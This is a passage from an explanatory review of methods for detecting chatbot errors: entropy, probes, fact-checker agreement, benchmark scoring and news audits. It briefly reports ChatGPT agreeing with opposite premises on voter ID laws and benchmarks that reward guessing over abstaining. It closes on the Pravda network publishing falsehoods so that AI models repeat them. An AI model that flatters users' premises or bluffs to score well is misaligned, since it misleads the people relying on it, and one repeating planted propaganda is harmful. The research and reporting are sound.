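Sampling can catch an error only if the model's answers vary. A model that has learned a myth may repeat it in all ten answers, in which case the semantic entropy will be 0, as it would be for a well-known fact. *SAC3* (2023) made this objection early on, arguing that a model's agreement with itself is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used trivia and science questions to measure the problem. When a model got a question wrong, they asked it the same question 15 more times. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 answers meant the same as the first. The table shows the range of AUROC scores across four models and two sets of questions.

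| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to fail here because the researchers had selected errors that didn't vary. It can even score below 0.5, since some correct answers vary more than these errors do. The weaker results for probes are more informative because probes don't depend on sampling. These results suggest that consistent errors also look more like correct answers in a model's activations.

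Adding a second model helped because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. A second model is less useful when both models have learned the same myth.

Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Across nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 300 varying errors and 100 consistent ones, and a larger model makes 100 of each. The larger model is more accurate, but sampling can't catch 50% of its errors, compared with 25% of the small model's.

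Consistent errors are also more common in some subjects and models than in others. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 older models multiple-choice tests and varied irrelevant details, such as the order of the options. On TruthfulQA, a test that focuses on popular misconceptions, Llama 3 8B Instruct got 61% of the questions wrong on average, but its choice changed on only 17% of all the questions. It must therefore have given the same wrong answer every time on at least 43% of them.

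Two models with about the same accuracy can make very different kinds of error. On a medical test, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 2 13B Chat both got about 65% of the questions wrong. The same calculation gives consistent errors on at least 34% of the questions for the first model and at least 4% for the second, whose choices changed much more often.

Inconsistent and consistent errors can also do different harm. Ganesh and colleagues describe a medical question about a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease. The base version of Llama 3 8B gave different answers when the order of the options changed. The Instruct version always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A doctor who asked twice might notice the base version's inconsistency, but getting the same answer again from the Instruct version would make it seem more trustworthy.

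The researchers also evaluated four common warning scores on three tests, giving 12 comparisons. The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of them, but between right and wrong answers in only six. These comparisons used averages for whole models, so the scores may predict individual errors better than the results suggest. All four scores were based on uncertainty, and the study didn't include probes.

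### Do probes work on new subjects?

Probes often do very well on questions similar to those they trained on. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROC scores between 0.90 and 1.00 for three small models on new examples from the same four datasets. Mrykhin and Malykh gave probes a harder test by training them on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical exams) and testing them on the third. An ordinary probe scored between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. Their improved probe scored between 0.52 and 0.63.

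Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, show how a detector can get a good score without detecting errors. They studied RAGTruth, a grounding dataset in which models answer questions, summarise documents or turn structured data into text. For Llama 2 7B, people had found hallucinations in 86% of the texts based on structured data, but in only 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

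A rule that flagged all texts based on structured data, and only those, had an AUROC of 0.71, while a leading detector that reads activations scored 0.73. The detector's score fell to between 0.40 and 0.64 when the researchers looked at each task separately. A probe they trained to recognise prompts with structured data did so perfectly. A detector could therefore score well by learning which task the model was doing, without distinguishing good texts from bad ones. Detectors trained on RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 overall on another dataset.

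*Grounding Probes* reports a smaller effect of the same kind. Its probe scored 0.894 on RAGTruth's tasks combined but averaged 0.859 when the researchers scored each task separately. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that superficial changes to how statements are presented also make it harder to tell true ones from false ones using a model's activations.

Other results are more encouraging. When Tan and colleagues trained probes on trivia and tested them on science, or the reverse, the probes still scored 0.86 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Obeso and colleagues' simple probe scored 0.86 on mathematics problems, although they had trained it only to find invented details. But on long answers, their probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long ones.

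One possible explanation is that trivia and science questions both call for short factual answers, so a probe transfers more easily between them than from trivia to mathematics. Obeso and colleagues also used about 25,000 training answers, many of them long, on a wide range of subjects. But these studies used different models, labels and definitions of error, so they can't show which difference matters most. A developer who wants to use a probe on legal questions should first test it on checked legal answers.

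### Judging a text by its style, source or spread

*Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes fact verification from fake news detection. Fact verification deals with a claim or a few sentences, while fake news detection judges whether a longer text, such as a news article, is trustworthy. A classifier can attempt fake news detection without checking any claim, by learning from labelled articles to find patterns in the writing, the outlet's record or the accounts that share the articles. The *DariMis* classifier similarly uses only the titles and descriptions of videos.

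Such patterns can be useful. A website that has published many false stories is likely to publish more. But a classifier can also score well because of how researchers built the dataset. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 true articles from one news agency and 5,000 false ones from ten hoax sites, and the agency puts its name at the start of every article. A classifier that looks only for this name would label every article correctly without learning anything about falsehood. Removing the name might not help much, because the classifier could still recognise the agency's house style.

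An article's subject or date can also mislead a classifier. If 90% of a dataset's articles about vaccines are false, the classifier may associate the word "vaccine" with falsehood and flag an accurate announcement from a health ministry. If the false articles come from an election year and the true ones from the following year, the classifier may be able to separate them by the candidates' names alone.

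Randomly dividing the articles into training and test sets doesn't reveal these problems, because both sets contain the same sources, subjects and dates. Researchers need to test the classifier on outlets, topics and periods it hasn't seen. They also need to know what the labels mean. If articles are labelled by their outlet's reputation, a reputable newspaper's mistake counts as true and a hoax site's accurate weather report counts as false, so a classifier trained on those labels is predicting the outlet's reputation.

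Another disadvantage of sharing patterns is that they appear only after people have started sharing. A classifier that needs an hour of reposts can't warn the people who read the post during that hour. Private chatbot answers leave no such patterns.

### Detecting AI writing and detecting falsehood

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2020), Schuster and colleagues tested whether writing style could be used to detect false stories written by language models. They found that style can reveal that a machine wrote a text, which helps when someone passes off a model's writing as a person's, but it didn't reliably separate false machine-written text from truthful machine-written text. A model can write both in much the same style, and adding the word "not" can reverse a claim while leaving the rest of an article unchanged.

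Suppose language models write 1,000 posts, 100 of which are false. A perfect detector of machine authorship would flag all 1,000, so only 10% of the flagged posts would be false. It would miss every falsehood written by a person. Language models also write some Community Notes on X, so a platform that treated machine authorship as a sign of falsehood would flag corrections too.

Writing style is also easy to change. Vykopal and colleagues describe research in which a language model rewrites claims in a neutral style before another system checks them, which makes that system harder to fool. Someone could likewise use a model to make a hoax read like an ordinary news report.

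The work on probes from 2025 and 2026 offers an alternative by showing that one model can find errors in text that another model wrote. However, the studies mostly cover mistakes models made while trying to answer questions, and deliberate misinformation may be harder to detect. If someone tells a model to write that a vaccine causes infertility, every version it produces may repeat the claim, so comparing the versions would not reveal that it is false. A second model might recognise this well-known falsehood from its training, but it would be much less help with a newly invented rumour.

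### What to check, when to abstain and what to believe

These methods are most useful for deciding what to check. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 names, dates and citations, 200 of them invented. At the rates Obeso and colleagues report, their best probe would flag 144 of the invented details and 80 of the genuine ones. A fact-checker who looked up only these 224 would find 72% of the errors with less than a quarter of the work. But 56 of the 776 unflagged details would also be invented, so the fact-checker couldn't treat them as verified.

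A website's poor record or a suspicious sharing pattern can also be a reason to check a post sooner. None of these signals measures harm, so someone who wants to prevent injuries should check even confident answers about medicines, because a consistent error about a drug may produce no warning.

Developers can also use methods that examine a model to decide when a chatbot should abstain. On a test of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B tried to answer about 80% of them and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Obeso and colleagues made it stop and answer "I don't know" whenever a probe's score passed a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Whether developers accept that loss depends partly on how tests score abstention. Style and source are little help in deciding when a chatbot should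 abstain, since all of its answers come from the same source and may be written in the same style.

Neither approach is enough to decide what to believe. Low entropy means that a model keeps giving the same answer, and a good reputation means that a source has usually been right before. Both can make a claim more likely to be true, but a reader still has to check evidence about the claim itself. Ten identical recommendations of tetracycline for the pregnant patient would have an entropy of 0, but the doctor would still have to consult a drug reference to discover the risk.

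## Do fact-checkers agree on what is true?

Researchers score automatic checkers against human verdicts, so the scores mean little if people often disagree about the same claim. Disagreement is also a problem for all three positions on truth and harm, because each relies to some extent on fact-checkers' verdicts.

### Agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label. Two people can agree often by luck, especially if they both use one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

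κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Wack and Warren had two people read 100 of Grok's replies on X and record which verdict Grok had given. Chance agreement is how often the two people would have matched if they had assigned verdicts at random, but used each verdict as often as they actually did.

| Label | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Probability that both choose it by chance |
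|---|---|---|---|
| True | 48 | 46 | 0.48 × 0.46 = 0.221 |
| False | 31 | 29 | 0.31 × 0.29 = 0.090 |
| Mixed | 14 | 19 | 0.14 × 0.19 = 0.027 |
| Declined to answer | 7 | 6 | 0.07 × 0.06 = 0.004 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 0.342 |

The coders agreed on 84 of the 100 replies, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.342) / (1 − 0.342), or 0.76. When both coders chose true or false, they agreed on 71 of 72 replies. They agreed on only 13 of the 28 replies that at least one of them coded as "mixed" or "declined". They were only reading what Grok had written, which should be easier than finding out whether a post is true.

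Kappa is especially useful when one label is much more common than the others. If two fact-checkers each called 92% of claims false and 8% true without reading them, they would still agree about 85% of the time, but their kappa would be 0.

### Does a political statement have one truth value?

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argue that fact-checkers wrongly treat political facts as unambiguous. They object to fact-checkers who give one verdict to a statement containing several facts, or who rate predictions about future events. In their view, these fact-checkers mistake genuine disagreements about the facts for falsehoods.

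Suppose a mayor says, "My policing plan cut burglaries by a fifth." Police figures show that burglaries did fall by a fifth, but they also fell in nearby towns without such a plan. Two fact-checkers could both read this evidence correctly and still rate the statement differently. One might call it "mostly true" because the figure is right, while the other might call it "mostly false" because the plan probably wasn't the cause. George Osborne's claim that household income was rising caused a similar problem, because whether it was true depended on which period people compared.

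Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had taken examples from outlets that didn't check facts regularly or consistently, and that they hadn't measured how common the faults were. Amazeen compared fact-checkers' verdicts, found them highly consistent, and argued that fact-checking remains useful as long as some political deception is unambiguous.

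Agreement among fact-checkers is evidence against the broadest form of the objection, that political statements rarely have a settled truth value. If that were so, independent fact-checkers should often reach different verdicts. But they can also agree because they rely on the same official figures or share the same assumptions, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. They can also easily agree that a claim contains some inaccuracy if they mostly choose inaccurate claims.

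The objection is strongest when a fact-checker has to give a complicated statement a single label. Separate verdicts on the fall in burglaries and on its cause would remove much of the disagreement about the mayor, but people could still disagree about how much evidence is needed to accept a cause.

### Comparing published verdicts

Chloe Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared verdicts from PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Only about one in ten statements had a verdict from both. On those statements the kappa was 0.52, which Lim considered much too low for social science research. By contrast, when two research assistants labeled the topics of conversations with Grok, Bobek and colleagues described their kappa of 0.558 as "moderate" agreement.

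Lee and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023). They found 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked. After they adjusted for minor differences in ratings, only one pair of verdicts conflicted.

These results are compatible. If one outlet rates a claim "false" and another rates it "mostly false", they disagree about the exact rating but agree that readers shouldn't believe the claim. The kind of claim probably also affects how often fact-checkers agree. Lim compared verdicts on politicians' statements, whereas Snopes also checks many viral rumours, which are often easier to settle.

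Lim found that fact-checkers agreed more on outright falsehoods and obvious truths than on statements around "half true" and "mostly false". A single piece of evidence can settle a clear falsehood. For instance, a live interview with an actor today disproves a rumour that the actor died yesterday. But to call a claim "half true", a fact-checker has to decide how much its missing context matters, and there is no exact line between "half true" and "mostly false". Two fact-checkers can therefore agree on all the facts and still choose different ratings.

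Two verdicts can also seem to conflict because they answer different questions. Wack and Warren examined 171 Community Notes that X displayed on posts Grok had judged true. They used Claude to classify what each note objected to, and no human checked the classifications. They found that 57.3% of the notes said the post's central claim was false. Another 37.4% didn't dispute the central claim but objected to the framing, added context, corrected a detail or said the information was out of date. Counting all 171 notes as disagreements about truth would therefore exaggerate the conflict.

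### Comparing AI bots with professional fact-checkers

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied requests that X users made to Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025. According to Wack and Warren, the September 2026 version of the paper, now called *Fact-checking using AI*, counts 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests.

People who asked Grok to check a post were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Since users chose which posts to question, these ratings don't show how accurate each party's posts are in general.

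The researchers also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers. Two versions of the paper give different results.

| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the comparison | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Difference | 9.5 points | 1.4 points |

Bobek and colleagues wrote that Grok agrees with professionals only about 54% of the time, which matches the 54.5% in the smaller comparison. That figure and the 57.9% in the larger comparison measure how often Grok's rating matched a professional's, not how often Grok was right. In the larger comparison, three hired fact-checkers rated posts as true, false or uncertain. If they used the three labels equally often, they would agree a third of the time by chance, so 59.3% agreement would give a kappa of only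 0.39.

The gap between Grok and the professional fact-checkers shrank by 8.1 points from one version to the next. Only 3.4 points of this came from Grok's higher score. The other 4.7 points, more than half, came from the fact-checkers agreeing less with each other.

In the February version, Perplexity's bot agreed with the fact-checkers 57.7% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the Grok bot on X did, and their agreement with the fact-checkers wasn't significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. A score for the Grok bot therefore may not apply to other versions of Grok.

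The two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one bot said true and the other said false, and on the remaining 33.8% they disagreed more mildly. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that the bots also rated between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes considered misleading as true. Some of those posts may have been accurate but lacked context, like many of the posts in Wack and Warren's data.

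The February version also describes an experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Reading an AI fact-check made participants' beliefs meaningfully more accurate, and the effect was about as large as in studies of professional fact-checking. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A correction's effect can therefore depend on where readers think it came from.

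### A good checker or unreliable labels?

Grok's 57.9% is close to the 59.3% agreement between professionals. Grok may be about as accurate as a professional, or the professionals' ratings may be too inconsistent to show how accurate Grok is. Two simplified models of the 188 posts fit these figures but lead to different conclusions.

In the "mistakes" model, every post has one correct label. Each fact-checker chooses it with probability a and otherwise picks one of the two wrong labels at random, independently of the others. Two fact-checkers agree if both are right or both make the same mistake:

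a² + (1 − a)² / 2 = 0.593

This gives a = 0.75. In the "ambiguity" model, a share c of the posts is clear and all the fact-checkers label them correctly. On the rest, no label is better than the others, so everyone, including Grok, chooses at random:

c + (1 − c) / 3 = 0.593

This gives c = 0.39. The table shows what each model would imply about Grok.

| | Mistakes model | Ambiguity model |
|---|---|---|
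| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Posts with a correct label that Grok gets right | 73% | 96% |
| Agreement a perfect checker would reach | 75% | 59.3% |
| Grok's agreement when all three fact-checkers agree | 72% | 87% |

If the fact-checkers make independent mistakes, a perfect checker would match each of them 75% of the time, which is more often than they match each other. If they disagree because the posts are ambiguous, the limit is 59.3%, and Grok is nearly perfect on the clear posts. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the fact-checkers may also share some mistakes.

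The last row suggests a way to distinguish the two explanations. Researchers can score a checker separately on posts where all the professionals agree. If it makes many errors on those posts, ambiguity probably doesn't explain its low score. They can also ask new experts to investigate the cases where the checker and the original labels disagree, without telling them which verdict came from the machine.

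Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *NewsBench* that human labels can be a large part of the problem. They had specialists with fact-checking experience judge claims from chatbots' answers about politics and current events. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but also works with more than two raters. Alpha was only 0.39 for whether a claim was true, compared with 0.83 for the type of source a chatbot had cited, such as scholarly or commercial.

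The researchers also reviewed more than 200 claims that their AI judge had labeled false and the experts had labeled true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right to flag the claim or the claim was ambiguous. Simply comparing the judge's labels with the experts' would have counted every case as the judge's mistake. The review could not, however, find claims that both the judge and the experts got wrong.

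The labelling rules explain some of these cases. The specialists could call a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and had to call every other claim "true", including ambiguous ones. A "true" label could mean either that the evidence supported a claim or that nobody had refuted it. A third label for unsettled claims would separate these two meanings, though people might disagree about when to use it.

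Many tests don't measure how often human fact-checkers agree. In the test of 15 models on PolitiFact claims described earlier, each model had to predict PolitiFact's exact rating. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes six possible ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". A model with a low score could still have come close on many claims. To interpret the score, researchers would need to know how often a second team of professionals would choose the same rating as PolitiFact.

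### The supply of verdicts

Professional fact-checkers rarely publish "true" verdicts. Wack and Warren analysed *FACTors*, a dataset of fact-checks from 39 organisations published between 1995 and 2025. Only 8% of 115,952 verdicts were "true", or 11% including "mostly true". Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 fact-checks, the median share of "true" verdicts was 1.1%. Community Notes doesn't supply "true" verdicts either, since X never displays notes that confirm a post.

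The share of "true" verdicts also fell, from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. Newer organisations account for only part of the fall, because the share dropped to 7% even among those already active by 2018.

This shortage makes it hard to measure how often a checker rejects true claims. A developer who collected 1,000 verdicts from an organisation with the median share of "true" verdicts would get about 11 of them. If the checker rejected 3 of those 11 claims, its error rate on true claims in general could plausibly be from 6% to 61%. Developers can write more true claims for a test, but these may be easier to check than the ones people doubt in real life.

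The shortage comes largely from how fact-checkers choose claims. Wisconsin Watch, a news organisation that answers readers' questions with "yes" or "no", is an exception, and 73.7% of its fact-checks in the dataset have "true" verdicts. More local American newsrooms are now publishing similar short answers through the Gigafact project, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab. This could provide more confirmed claims for testing, although many will be about local issues.

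Fewer organisations are now producing verdicts. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, down from 441 at the end of 2025 and a peak of 464 in 2024. This fall is small compared with the earlier growth from roughly 180 projects at the end of 2016. Output has fallen too. In the first five months of 2025, fact-checkers tagged about 38,000 articles with ClaimReview, a labelling system that many of them use, down from about 40,500 in the same months of 2024.

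Closures also make agreement harder to measure, because researchers need at least two organisations to check the same claim. *The Washington Post* abandoned its Fact Checker column after Glenn Kessler, its longtime writer, left in July 2025, so researchers can no longer repeat Lim's comparison with new verdicts from the same two outlets.

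## What do tests of chatbots count as a failure?

Published failure rates for chatbots range from a few percent to 90%, and disagreement between fact-checkers explains only part of that range. In May 2026, an audit found flaws in 90% of the answers that Google's Gemini and three other chatbots gave about the US midterm elections. Late that year, Gemini 4 had a "hallucination rate" of 4% on another test. Both figures can be correct, because the tests differed in their questions, their conditions and what they counted as a failure.

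### Short questions with one answer

The simplest tests use questions whose answer is a single fact, such as someone's date of birth. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 such questions. An AI grader compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Grading these replies is much easier than scoring a long answer claim by claim, but a model that improves on short questions may not make fewer mistakes in long answers.

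The choice of questions affects the score. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that SimpleQA contained wrong reference answers and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions. Correcting or removing faulty questions and accepting small numerical differences raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tested, from 54.0 to 58.4. When they then dropped questions that several leading models had all answered correctly, the same model's score fell to 55.6. Because they deliberately kept hard questions, this score doesn't mean that Gemini gets nearly half of everyday questions wrong.

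Web search makes a much bigger difference. Haas and colleagues tested the models without it, and report that allowing search gives nearly perfect results. SimpleQA Verified therefore measures how accurately a model answers without searching, which matters less to someone whose chatbot searches the web.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines four tests: questions about images, questions answered from memory, questions answered with web search, and an updated version of the FACTS Grounding test. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average at launch, 68.8%, but its scores ranged from 46.1% on images to 83.8% with search. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, although the two tests used different questions.

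The image test also counts omissions as failures. An answer passes only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the image, common knowledge or a list of facts written by people. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its answers, but only 44.1% passed, so its failure rate is 35.3% if only contradictions count and 55.9% if omissions count too. Small errors also count. One description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was in white text on the mural, when it was in black text below. Human annotators agreed with only 63.4% of the contradictions that the AI judge reported.

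### Why scoring only right answers rewards guessing

Most tests reward guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". In 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

For example, in results from Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 tried to answer 35.5% of the questions and got 16.3% of the full set wrong. GPT-4o tried to answer 97.0% and got 62.6% wrong, but it also guessed right more often, so its accuracy was higher, at 34.4% compared with 19.2%. Its F1 score, which combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that were right, was also higher.

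Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, above which a model should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, then

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above 0 only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2. A model that is 60% sure should abstain, because its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining are equally good.

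Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One abstains when it doesn't know, and the other always guesses.

| | Abstains when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 70 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 60 | 40 |
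| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 60 | −20 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, add that a test should tell the model the penalty for errors. They gave four leading models the SimpleQA questions, with and without a precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ. When the questions didn't include the scoring rules, the precaution lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the precaution raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

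When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the precaution improved the scores at every penalty they tried. With no penalty, they changed the precaution so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The models were also overconfident. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no precaution, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

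Users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, so a test that states its penalty for wrong answers is less like ordinary use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of products that answer questions from a collection of documents, doesn't tell the products about its penalty. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. The test therefore measures how cautious the products are by default.

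Someone also has to choose the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues say it would ideally reflect the harm an error could do, which depends on the question, the application and the users. A made-up meaning for an acronym usually matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. The test can mark each answer on the facts alone, but deciding how many right answers make up for a wrong one requires a judgement about harm.

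### Current scores

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test with a penalty of 1 point, which they built at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. An AI agent wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on law, health, software and other subjects. Models can't search the web, and their instructions say to answer only if confident. If c answers are correct, p partly correct and i incorrect, and the model declines a questions, then

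index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model got wrong, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. The rest are questions it answered partly correctly or didn't answer. When the test came out in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it got about 49% of all the questions wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, at only 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored 0 on the index and come fourth out of 36 models.

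Scores have risen quickly since then. In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking with an index of 33. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, at 57% correct, but came third with an index of 20 because it also got about 37% wrong. By September, GPT-6 Astra was first with 44. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra isn't in the top three for index, accuracy or hallucination rate.

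Those figures give three different failure rates for Claude Fable 5.2. It got about 12% of the questions wrong and failed to give a fully correct answer to 21%, so its hallucination rate is about 12 / 21, or 57%. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. But neither is in the top three for the index, where third place is 64, so they can have answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly, fewer than Claude Fable 5.2, though they also made fewer mistakes. The model with the next-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, is the very small LFM3-1.7B, which probably declines most questions.

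Test conditions can also inflate a model's scores. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published scores for GPT-6 Astra were the highest the model reached at any effort setting. A user on a lower setting may get worse answers than the ones that earned those scores. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune that OpenAI didn't always properly explain how it ran the tests.

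### Audits of answers about the news

Journalists and fact-checkers who audit chatbots ask about current events and judge the whole answer, including its sources. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant problem. A third had serious problems with sources, and a fifth had major inaccuracies. Roughly a quarter of the answers therefore had a significant problem but no major inaccuracy.

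In May 2026, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reported a much higher figure. Forum AI gave 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and found 90% of the answers about the midterms flawed because they contained a factual error, leaned towards one party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. More than half therefore failed only because of bias or sources.

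Even the 36% covers errors of very different sizes. Gemini said some health insurance premiums in Arkansas would rise by 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%. Other answers gave a share price a few dollars off. A single error of either kind made an answer count as inaccurate, so a chatbot that writes long, detailed answers has more chances to fail.

Which chatbot does best also depends on the criterion. Across all topics, Forum AI found factual errors in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. But Claude had the best average score for source quality, and Claude and Gemini passed a neutrality test that the other two failed. ChatGPT agreed both when told that voter ID laws protect democracy and when told that they threaten it. Grok took the right-wing position both times.

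Before AI judges scored these answers, Forum AI adjusted the judges until they matched a consensus of experts 86% of the time. That is fairly high, given how weakly the specialists in the NewsBench paper by Wilde and colleagues agreed about which claims were true. But small error rates remain uncertain. If the judges wrongly flagged just 5% of the accurate answers, false alarms would account for about half of ChatGPT's 9% error rate.

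### Questions based on known falsehoods

Other audits start with a false claim and test whether chatbots repeat it. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on ten falsehoods spreading online. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard chose subjects on which false information was circulating, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often chatbots are wrong in general.

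NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, tested six chatbots with web access on 15 falsehoods spread by Russia, China or Iran. NewsGuard supplied the falsehoods, and the two organisations wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, such as "did this happen?", while the other assumed that the falsehood was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots challenged this premise.

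NPR checked whether each answer began by correcting the falsehood, accurately analysed the claim or its source at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria was a "debunk", one that met one or two was "muddled", and one that met none was a "fail". The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and NPR counted muddled answers as failures too.

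One of Meta AI's answers shows why the middle category matters. It repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and falsely attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. A careful reader might notice this warning, but someone who read only the beginning would believe the story. Google objected that many "failed" responses from its products contained useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions.

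NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, counting only complete failures. A search engine failed completely if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. So a chatbot can make many mistakes and still be better than what people used before. NPR checked the main point of each answer but not every sentence, so a "debunk" could still contain other errors.

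### Falsehoods planted for chatbots to find

Propagandists have published some falsehoods partly so that AI systems will repeat them. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, says the network aims to fill search results and influence AI models more than to reach human readers. When NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on claims the network had spread, the chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time.

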